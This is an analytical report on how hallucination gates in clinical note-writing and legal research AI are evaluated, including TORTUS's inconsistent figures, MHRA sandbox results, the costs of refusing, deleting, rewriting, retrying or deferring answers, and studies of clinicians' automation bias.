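The second stage could also lower the catch rate. If it wrongly dismissed 10% of the correct flags, the whole system would fix at most 87% of the unsupported claims. Abridge reports no success rate for its corrections and no error rate for the notes that doctors receive. It also doesn't break down the 97% catch rate by severity, although it has a severity scale. Altered claims may be easier to catch than a model's own errors, and other detectors have done much worse on subtle errors than on obvious ones.

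### TORTUS's own figures for The Shell

TORTUS sells a similar note-writing product to hospitals and general practices in the UK. Its gate, The Shell, checks each statement in a draft against the transcript and anything the clinician typed in, then deletes or rewrites the unsupported ones. In *Hardening The Shell*, Khalil, an engineer at the company, explains that the verifiers that find an error also have to approve the proposed fix. Khalil gives the example of a note that turns paracetamol taken "when needed" into 500 mg twice daily.

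From September to December 2025, TORTUS ran The Shell on real consultations without changing the notes clinicians received. The share of notes with no detected hallucinations rose from about 34% to over 86%. The number of detected hallucinations fell 92.7%, from 81,253 to 5,919.

These figures are inconsistent. Khalil says the test covered more than 130,000 consultations in one place and more than 150,000 in another, all with hallucinations that the system had detected. Yet about a third of the notes supposedly had none before correction. If 66% of 130,000 notes had at least one hallucination, there were at least 85,800 hallucinations, more than the reported total. If 14% still had one after correction, at least 18,200 hallucinations should have remained, but the reported number is 5,919. The totals may cover only some of the notes, but Khalil doesn't say so.

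The company claims more in its marketing than its data support. Khalil promises that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note", although by the company's own count about 14% of notes still had some. Khalil also writes that the verifiers can't yet reliably detect subtler problems, such as contradictions within a note. TORTUS's product page, *The Shell*, advertises "92.7% detected hallucinations removed" and labels the figure as live, but it exactly matches the background test result. On another page, TORTUS claims that The Shell removes 93.1% of hallucinations, without the word "detected". TORTUS's *Welcome to The Shell blog* relabels the rise from 34% to 86% as a gain in "note accuracy".

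TORTUS also compared four products on 50 general practice consultations. Of its own notes, 86% were free of hallucinations, compared with 74% for Tandem, 66% for Heidi and 36% for Nabla. The lead over Tandem is only six notes, which could easily be chance. Khalil says that the company applied "consistent detection criteria" to all four products but doesn't say who or what checked the notes. If The Shell's own verifiers did, TORTUS had an advantage, because they had already corrected its notes but not those of the other products.

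### The Shell in the regulator's sandbox

TORTUS also tested The Shell in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies explore regulatory problems with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The MHRA published the results in July 2026 in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. TORTUS ran the tests and wrote its own chapter, and the MHRA notes that the case studies are not its policy position.

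The main outcome was "drift", meaning unsupported text that could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. TORTUS split each note into short chunks and counted the chunks with drift. It tested The Shell alone and together with a second safeguard, which blocks typed instructions such as a request for a diagnosis.

| | No safeguards | The Shell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
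| Simulated data: chunks with drift | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Simulated data: notes with any drift | 56% | 13% | 10% |
| Real use: chunks with drift | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Real use: notes with any drift | 39% | 17% | 20% |

(TORTUS's text gives the last figure for chunks in real use as 1.3%.)

With both safeguards on, drift fell by 86% in the simulated data but by less than 60% in real use. The simulated consultations were mostly public recordings and transcripts of staged visits, which TORTUS acknowledges lack the interruptions, background noise and overlapping speech of real ones. The company had also added a prompt to every simulated consultation, and many of these prompts were designed to make the model err. The second safeguard helped with those prompts but had no significant effect in real use, where clinicians rarely write prompts like them.

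Khalil mentions a typical day with 5,000 notes. If 20% of them contain drift, 1,000 notes a day would include at least one unsupported statement that might affect a patient's care. TORTUS acknowledges that the remaining drift is significant across thousands of consultations.

The sandbox results are less favourable than the company's earlier ones. The share of unsupported chunks in real notes fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, a reduction of just under two-thirds, whereas detected hallucinations fell by 92.7% in the background test. In the background test, 14% of notes still contained a hallucination of any kind. In the sandbox, 20% contained one that could affect care, although such notes should be a smaller group. The tests used different notes and perhaps different settings, so comparing them can't show which figures are more accurate. But a hospital that had seen only the company's blog post would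 expect far fewer hallucinations than there were in the sandbox notes.

### How independent the sandbox measure was

TORTUS measured drift in two steps. An automated check compared each chunk with the source and flagged the unsupported ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then classified each flagged chunk by whether it could affect care. GPT-5.2 could remove chunks from the list but not add any, so an invented dose that the first check missed never counted as drift.

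GPT-5.2 also seems to have removed few of the chunks that the first check flagged, so the drift rate is close to the share of chunks flagged by that check. In real notes without safeguards, 3.0% of chunks were flagged as unsupported and 2.9% had drift. With both safeguards, the figures were 1.1% and 1.2%. These two figures come from samples of 1,745 and 580 notes, which may be why the drift rate is the higher one.

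The result depends almost entirely on that first check, and TORTUS doesn't say whether The Shell uses the same one. *How we operate as a Class IIa device*, a TORTUS post from June 2026, suggests that the two are closely connected. It describes the AI system that measures hallucinations in live use and says this layer "recently became an actuator, the Shell", which means the company turned its measuring system into its gate. The weaker sandbox results suggest that the checks are not identical, because a gate graded by its own check should have scored closer to 92.7%. The drift measure is therefore at best partly independent of The Shell.

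Clinicians' judgements could have settled the question, and TORTUS had planned for clinicians to label a set of notes for drift. But its chapter reports no such labels and no comparison between GPT-5.2 and human reviewers. Its limitations section covers only a workshop that was part of the project. TORTUS does use clinicians to measure accuracy during development, and its staff published the underlying definitions in a journal article, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). That work gives TORTUS a way to test its checker against people, but it doesn't show how accurate the checker was in the sandbox.

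The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) cites the fall from 39% to 20% as evidence that a language model without safeguards can stray outside a product's intended purpose. The data support that conclusion even if the check misses many errors, but they are much weaker evidence that only 20% of notes still have a problem.

### Why a gate shouldn't grade itself

Suppose a gate's check catches a share s of all errors, and the gate removes a share r of those errors. The real reduction in errors is s × r. If the company uses the same check to count errors before and after gating, it will report a reduction of r, whatever s is. The table uses TORTUS's r of 92.7% and a hypothetical total of 1,000 errors.

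| Catch rate of the check | Errors counted before | Errors counted after | Reported reduction | Errors really left | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 73 | 93% | 73 | 93% |
| 90% | 900 | 66 | 93% | 166 | 83% |
| 70% | 700 | 51 | 93% | 351 | 65% |
| 50% | 500 | 37 | 93% | 537 | 46% |

False alarms also make the reported result look better, because when the gate deletes a true statement, its own check counts it as a hallucination removed. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, only about half of the checker's flags were real errors. If The Shell's flags were equally accurate, about half of the "hallucinations" it removed would have been true statements. That study used a different checker, so its figure can't be applied to The Shell, but TORTUS hasn't published a false-alarm rate that would rule this out.

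Rewritten text has a similar problem. In the paracetamol example, The Shell might propose "paracetamol 500 mg when needed", although the patient never mentioned a dose. If the verifiers overlook the dose, the new sentence passes, and the company counts it as a successful correction.

Deleting text can also improve the score while making the note worse. The sandbox study measured precision, the share of chunks in the note that the source supports. A note with 40 chunks, one of them unsupported, has a precision of 97.5%. If the gate deletes that chunk and 20 supported ones, precision rises to 100%. TORTUS also tracks recall, the share of the consultation that the note captures, but reported only precision for the sandbox study. X-on, which resells the product, says in *How The Shell supports reliable AI for clinicians* that users don't currently see the edits. Doctors are therefore unlikely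 to notice what is missing.

When software selects which outputs people review, the reviewers can find its false alarms but are unlikely to find the errors it missed. TORTUS, for example, sends notes with low automated scores to a clinical administrator, and Pieces sends flagged summaries to a physician.

### Legal tools that promised no hallucinations

In law, outsiders tested the advertised claims. LexisNexis had said in its marketing that its research tool Lexis+ AI gave "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters had told customers that its tools avoided hallucinations by drawing on trusted legal content. For the paper *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, put about 200 legal questions to these products in 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

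Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often than any of these tools, on 43% of the questions.

Lexis+ AI was more reliable than Ask Practical Law AI, although both had the same hallucination rate. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about a fifth accurately and left most of the rest incomplete. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 21% of those from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

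The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. A promise about linked citations can be true under a narrower definition that only requires the links to lead to real cases. But an answer can link to a real case and misstate it, and a lawyer who relied on that answer would still be wrong.

These products have changed since 2024, so the rates describe older versions. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial published in 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete legal tasks with and without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced more. Later that year, the testing company Vals AI reported overall scores of 74–78% for three specialised research tools and ChatGPT, compared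 with 69% for lawyers. Those scores combine accuracy with other qualities and are not hallucination rates. Neither test included the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products, so neither shows whether those products have improved.

### What a sound evaluation would report

A sound evaluation needs people to check a random sample of the statements the gate passed and another of those it flagged, without knowing which sample each statement came from. Suppose a gate flags 3,000 statements in a month and passes 97,000. Clinicians check 300 of the flagged statements and find that 180 are unsupported. They also check 1,000 of the passed statements and find that 10 are unsupported.

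Scaled up, the counts come to about 1,800 errors among the flagged statements and about 970 among the passed ones, so the catch rate is 1,800 out of 2,770, or 65%. The gate also flagged 1,200 of the 97,230 supported statements, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. The residual error rate is 1%, with an upper limit of about 1.7%, at which the catch rate would be 52%. If the company had graded the gate with its own check, it could have reported that the gate removed nearly all the errors.

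If the gate rewrites text, the clinicians also have to check the final wording. They need a third sample, drawn from the recordings, to find omissions. Along with the results, the developer should publish the sample sizes, the definition of an error, the threshold, the software version and how often the clinicians disagreed with one another.

The severity of errors needs separate figures. Experts who advised the MHRA preferred a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors to a single precision score. They also wanted a comparison with current practice, since clinicians make mistakes in their own notes. If a gate leaves errors in 1% of statements, the resulting notes might still be better than those typed at the end of a long shift, but only a test that grades both kinds of notes in the same way can show that.

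The test should also include hospitals that did not help develop the product. Few published studies do this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two used data from outside institutions and only one analysed risks to patients.

Developers can keep using an automated judge between rounds of human review, as long as they check the judge too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge periodically rescore a small, fixed set of human-labelled examples. If its scores change, the judge has changed, and a fall in the reported hallucination rate may be due to that change rather than to better notes.

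## What happens to an answer the gate stops

Stopping a wrong answer helps only if the reader is better off with whatever replaces it. A system can refuse to answer, delete the doubtful claim, rewrite it, generate a new answer or hand the case to a person. Each action can prevent one kind of harm and cause another.

| Action | Harm it prevents | New harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The reader acts on a wrong answer | The reader goes without a right answer, or concludes that none exists |
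| Delete the claim | A false claim spoils an otherwise useful answer | A needed fact disappears and nobody notices |
| Rewrite the claim | The reader gets an error or a gap | A right claim becomes wrong or vague |
| Generate again | One bad draft leaves the reader without an answer | Repeated tries produce a wrong draft that passes |
| Hand to a person | The software alone decides a doubtful case | The answer comes late, or nobody reads the case |

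### Refusing to answer

SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions from the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. It refuses if it can't find relevant information. AutoMedica tested it in the AI Airlock, the sandbox that TORTUS also used, against GPT-4o without a guideline library. The first results below come from the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, and those for a later version from the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). A refusal is wrongful if the system had the information it needed. (The MHRA calls such refusals omissions.)

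| | Tests | Hallucinations | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: SmartGuideline | 333 | 0 | 35 (10.5%) |
| First version: GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version: SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version: GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

All the hallucinations in the first test were major, which means they could have affected a clinical decision. The sample sizes in that test were very unequal, and GPT-4o's 80 questions give only a rough estimate of its rates. Its true hallucination rate could be from about 3% to 16%, and by the rule of three it might wrongly refuse up to 4% of questions. SmartGuideline's observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%. The differences between the systems are still too large to be due to chance.

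The pilot report lists 413 tests for the first version instead of 333, which lowers its refusal rate to 8.5%. The 413 may include GPT-4o's 80 tests by mistake, since 333 plus 80 is 413.

The first version could search only NICE guidelines, although many of the questions were about drugs. Its strict safety rules also made it fail when a question used slightly different wording. AutoMedica added data from the British National Formulary, a standard drug reference. In the later test, wrongful refusals were much rarer and no hallucinations appeared. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce refusals by giving the system better sources to search, without loosening the threshold. But the tests compared two whole systems, so they don't show how much the refusal rule contributed.

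Some refusals still depended on wording. The later version could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it did not answer a question about the "referral criteria" for the same condition.

The two reports differ on how much such refusals matter. According to the MHRA's pilot report, they carry no clinical risk because a doctor who gets no response has nothing to act on. Its risk scores, calculated as likelihood times severity, are 2 for SmartGuideline and 9 for GPT-4o. Experts at the MHRA's workshop thought missing information could sometimes be as harmful as a hallucination, especially if clinicians don't know it is missing.

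The workshop's view is more useful for setting a threshold. If a missing answer does no harm, then W = 0 and the rule W / (W + H) gives a limit of zero, so the gate should never release anything. A refusal can also mislead. In the first test, when SmartGuideline wrongly refused to answer, it reported that it lacked enough information, which a doctor could take to mean that NICE has no advice on the question. But a doctor who sees a refusal at least knows that she has no answer, and she can open the guideline herself.

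### Deleting a claim

Suppose a draft answer includes instructions for a doctor to give 5 mg of a drug twice daily and to halve the dose in kidney failure. The gate finds no support for the second instruction in the passage it retrieved, so it deletes it. The first instruction is true and well supported, but a doctor who follows it will give a patient with kidney failure twice the right dose. If the system had refused to answer, she would probably have looked up the dose, but the shortened answer looks complete, so she has no reason to.

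A silent deletion can be worse than a visible refusal. The system could reduce the danger by leaving a marker such as "dose in kidney failure: not verified". Users of The Shell currently don't see its deletions or edits.

AI-written notes and summaries leave things out even before a gate deletes anything. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. They could report only the gaps they noticed, so the comments may undercount omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* also found omissions more common than hallucinations. The software most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients described.

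A gate with a weak detector has to delete many claims to meet a strict target. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) set a gate so that 95% of responses should contain no unsupported claim. They tested two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three sets. The gate met the target, with 96–97% of responses free of unsupported claims, up from 56–76% before filtering. But it kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of the responses empty.

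The 96–97% includes the empty responses. In the worst case, only 9.7% of responses had any text left, and 2.8–4.2% of all responses still contained an unsupported claim. So 29–43% of the responses a reader would see contained one.

A better gate would probably delete less. This one scored claims by their similarity to the question and the retrieved text, so a claim with one wrong number can easily score well. Rehman and Yeh also calibrated it on only 30 questions at a time, so a 95% target required the strictest of the 30 settings.

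Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that filtering can remove claims but never add a correct one. They propose measuring how many of the answers that contained enough correct information before filtering still do afterwards. A hospital could use this measure to find omissions that the gate causes.

### Rewriting a claim

Rewriting can correct an error without leaving a gap, but it can also turn a false alarm into a new error. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, the system rewrote flagged claims and checked them again, for 1.3 rounds on average. It fully corrected 38 of the 59 confirmed errors and narrowed the claims in eight others. Six remained unresolved, and in four the correction itself caused new harm. The other three persisted despite correction or had mixed results.

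In 15 further cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an incorrect one. In 11 others, a claim had support from another medical source but not from the guideline library, and the system weakened it until the checker accepted it. For example, a recommendation to start a treatment might become advice to consider it, which is harder to call false but less useful.

The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors that the checker flagged, including 17 that corrections had introduced. Masimov and colleagues describe the overall reduction from 284 errors as roughly tenfold. That is about right if only the 26 unresolved original errors count. If all 49 count, the reduction is about sixfold.

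### Generating another answer

Instead of repairing a draft, the system can discard it and try again. Suppose that on one hard question 95% of a model's drafts are wrong, and that the gate catches 90% of wrong drafts and stops 5% of right ones. On each try:

chance of releasing a wrong answer: w = 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%

chance of releasing a right answer: a = 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%

The gate therefore releases something with probability s = w + a = 14.25%. If the system retries until a draft passes, up to n times, and the tries are independent, the chance that it releases a wrong answer is:

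(w / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the equivalent formula for right answers. For the hard question, the results are:

| Tries allowed | Wrong answer released | Right answer released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 12.3% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

Two in three of the answers that pass the gate are wrong, however many tries the system makes. With a single try, the reader usually gets no answer to this question and so is protected from the wrong ones, but unlimited retries remove that protection because the system keeps trying until an answer passes.

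The effect is also large when hard questions are rare. Suppose that of 1,000 questions, 100 are like this one and 900 are easier ones for which 5% of drafts are wrong. If the model gets one try at each question, the gate releases 831 answers, of which 14 (1.7%) are wrong. If the model can retry without limit, the gate releases all 1,000, and about 72 (7.2%) are wrong. A company that allowed unlimited retries but tested only first drafts would report less than a quarter of the true error rate.

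*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in programming tasks, where software tests were the gate. The models solved easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries were mostly on hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The researchers then gave a right program a value of 1 and a wrong one a penalty. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models compared. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. For the hard question above, this happens at a penalty of 0.5, because right answers pass half as often as wrong ones.

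In practice, tries are not independent. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer and the gate keeps stopping it, retries release fewer wrong answers than the table shows. But if some wrong answers reliably pass the gate, each retry is another chance to produce one. In data that Iyengar analysed, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems.

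More tries may not produce a right answer either. On another set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B was right on an average of 27% of tries. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

Retries are still useful, because without them every false alarm discards a right answer. When Iyengar allowed a coding agent a single attempt at each task, adding a gate cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. However, success rate counts a missing answer as no better than a wrong one, which makes it a poor measure for a pharmacy, where a wrong answer can be more dangerous than none.

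A threshold calibrated on first drafts doesn't guarantee the same error rate after several tries, so a system that retries needs a fixed limit on retries, and its developer has to evaluate the answers that come out of the whole process. Iyengar's method uses a small labelled pilot to choose the number of tries and the strictness of the gate. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

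### Handing the case to a person

Deferral works only if someone has time to review the stopped answers. If the system produces 1,000 answers a day and each review takes three minutes, the example gate would stop 140 answers and create seven hours of work a day. Only 45 of the 140 answers are wrong, so each error found takes more than nine minutes of review.

One person could just about do this in an eight-hour shift, but some answers would have to wait. Suppose the stopped answers arrive at random, 17.5 an hour, and the reviewer can handle 20 an hour on average. The standard queueing formula is:

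average wait = (arrivals / capacity) / (capacity − arrivals)

When the gate stops 140 answers a day, the average wait is 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. At a sustained 155 a day, it would rise to about an hour and a half. A slightly stricter threshold can therefore make deferral useless for urgent questions.

The workload would be easier to manage if the system deferred only the cases in which a person is likely to do better. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, was designed to do this for predictive AI that reads medical images, not for language models. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true result, for example from a biopsy, in each past case. CoDoC then estimates at which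 scores the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right, and defers new cases with those scores.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer. Normally, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC deferred difficult cases to these readers. Together they detected 68.3% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the readers alone. They also cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1%, and the clinicians' reading workload fell by 66%. The preprint reports 25% fewer false positives, but these rates imply a reduction of about 20%.

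On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have produced a significant improvement. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver fibrosis, also predictive AI, that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

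In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) acknowledge that the CoDoC research used only historical data. The clinicians had read the images in their ordinary work, so the results don't show how well they would read a queue of only difficult cases. The method is also hard to transfer to clinical notes, because it needs a known right answer and a separate human judgement for every past case.

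Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a deferral system around a language model. It reads reports of spinal MRI scans and decides whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the spine. The model states a probability, p₁, and a probe calculates another, p₂. The system bases its answer on the average of the two. Its confidence in that answer depends on how far p₂ is from an even chance:

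confidence = 2 × |p₂ − 0.5|

The system defers the cases with the lowest confidence and gives the reviewer the model's main reason for and against a diagnosis. The researchers tested this guidance on the 30 least certain of 540 predictions, with 20 people who had biomedical backgrounds but were not spine specialists. Each participant first answered alone. If the answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the guidance and could change the answer.

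All 20 participants became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than either they or the model alone. They also changed their answers more readily when the model was right than when it was wrong. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Participants saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model, so it couldn't help when both made the same mistake. The study also had no comparison group that learned of the disagreement without seeing the reasons, so the reasons may not explain all of the improvement. Specialists might also benefit less.

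### When nobody is available

Strong and colleagues let an organisation's risk appetite and operational constraints determine the share of cases deferred. Those constraints change during the day. A hospital may have a reviewer at noon and nobody at three in the morning, while the gate keeps stopping answers at the same rate.

Suppose the reviewer has only four hours and gets through 80 of the 140 stopped answers. If the remaining 60 wait, and the same thing happens every day, the backlog reaches 300 after five days. If the system releases them unread at the end of the day, about 19 of them will be wrong. Even if the reviewer corrects every error in the other 80, 24 wrong answers will reach readers instead of 5, although the gate's threshold hasn't changed.

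The right fallback depends on how long the reader can wait. A discharge summary can often stay in the queue until morning, as long as the ward can see that it is unfinished. A doctor who needs a dose now should get an immediate refusal, with a link to the drug reference or the number of the on-call pharmacist. Telling her that a reviewer will respond is dangerous if no reviewer is on duty, because she may wait before looking elsewhere.

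## How people respond to answers that are passed or withheld

When researchers estimate how well a person and a gated AI system will do together, they usually assume that the gate doesn't affect the person's own judgement. If the system withholds its output, the person decides as if the system had never been there. With coverage c, this gives:

accuracy of the team = c × (accuracy on released cases) + (1 − c) × (accuracy of the person alone)

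The last term can come from old records, as in the CoDoC study of mammograms, without a new experiment. But doctors may decide differently when they know that the system has withheld an answer or that an answer has passed a check.

### Withheld predictions in respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study used predictive AI rather than a language model, and written cases rather than live patients.

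The 45 cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and the chronic lung disease COPD, and a patient can have several of these or none. For each cause, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100, and the clinician decided whether to give the matching treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids).

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six cases included at least one misleading prediction. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see these predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" instead. The AI's other predictions stayed visible in both groups. Clinicians who saw the message had to confirm that it didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition before they could continue.

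Jabbour and colleagues built the filter from the known diagnoses. It withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. A real gate would not have these diagnoses, so the study measures how people react to withholding, separately from how well a detector identifies what to withhold. The table covers only the conditions with misleading predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

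| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the AI's misleading predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed extra needed ones, about as many as when the AI gave them a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

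The result is less firm than the rise from 31% to 42% suggests. The researchers' preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which withholding brought back almost to its starting level. Neither the rise in missed diagnoses nor the drop in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was significant. The researchers tested each AI group only against the cases without AI, so they report no test of the gain from 50% to 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the differences between them and the cases with AI.

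Withholding still looks better than the alternatives when all predictions are counted. For the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with everything shown and 83% with withholding. Weighted by the number of predictions, overall accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with withholding. The last figure would have been 79% if clinicians had treated the withheld conditions as well as they did without AI, which is the usual assumption. That assumption therefore overstates overall accuracy by only a point or two, but it leaves out the rise in missed treatments.

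Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. Or the visible predictions may have drawn their attention to the other causes. If the AI gives heart failure a score of 90 and defers on pneumonia, a doctor who now has a good explanation for the breathlessness may stop looking for another.

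A hallucination gate that removes part of an answer could have a similar effect. If it replaces one of the five sentences in a treatment plan with "not verified", the doctor may concentrate on the other four. But a study of numerical scores can't show how large that effect would be.

### The wording of a deferral

People can also do better when they learn that an AI has deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the AI, which was also predictive, had deferred. They judged 20 with no message, 20 after being told only that the AI had deferred, 20 after being told only its prediction, and 20 after being told both.

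People were 58.4% accurate with no message and 61.9% accurate when they learned only that the AI had deferred. The researchers think people took the deferral to mean that the photograph was difficult, and so looked harder. Adding the prediction cancelled most of the gain. Based on the averages they report, accuracy was about 59% with both messages and 56% with the prediction alone.

By design, the AI was right on half of these photographs, so its predictions could have helped as often as they hurt. But seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, which left less room for improvement. A gate that shows a doubtful draft with a warning could therefore do worse than one that hides the draft and reports a deferral.

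The two studies withheld different things, so their results don't contradict each other. In the wildlife study, a deferral left people with a single yes-or-no question and no other AI output to distract them, which is closer to a chatbot refusing a whole question. The clinicians had to judge three conditions with advice on only some of them, which is closer to reading a note with one sentence missing. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise, but their study shows that the wording of a deferral can change accuracy even when the gate and its threshold stay the same.

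### A simulation of suppressed predictions

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied a more realistic filter, but with simulated clinicians. A second model, the auditor, estimated which outputs of a predictive AI were likely wrong or uncertain and hid them. In two separate tasks, the AI used emergency department records from two US hospitals to predict death or intensive care, and whether a patient would return within 30 days.

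The simulated clinicians started from the decisions in the records and changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. When it did, they always changed the decision for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For other patients, they changed it 20% of the time.

The table gives the AUROC at one of the hospitals. Here, AUROC measures how well the decisions separate patients who had the bad outcome from those who didn't. The last column gives the range for three versions of the auditor.

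| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 87% | 77% | 80% | 77–78% |
| Return within 30 days | 81% | 91% | 81% | 91% |

Hiding predictions helped when the clinicians were better than the AI, because it protected them from bad advice, but it mostly removed good advice when the AI was better. The same pattern appeared at the other hospital, although on the second task there the clinicians did better alone than with any version of the auditor. A hospital therefore needs to know how its staff perform without AI before it can tell whether a filter will help them.

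The simulation can't show whether withholding predictions makes clinicians miss more, because it assumes that a clinician who sees no prediction keeps the recorded decision. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how users interpret a missing prediction. They warn that people might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or learn that the system hides bad ones and then trust the rest too much.

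### Errors with a convincing source

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of written advice. They believed the advice came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. It was right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

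A gate might strengthen this bias by giving people a reason to trust whatever passes. The closest evidence from professionals who used a language model is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 46 dermatology physicians using CORA, a system that answers questions and cites medical sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each citation supported it, and could change the original answer.

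Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended strongly on whether a citation seemed to support it:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
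| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The counts in the bottom row are small, and convincing citations weren't randomly assigned to answers. A physician whom CORA had already persuaded may also have been more willing to see a source as supporting the answer. The pattern is still worrying for grounding checks, because wrong answers with plausible sources are the ones most likely to pass.

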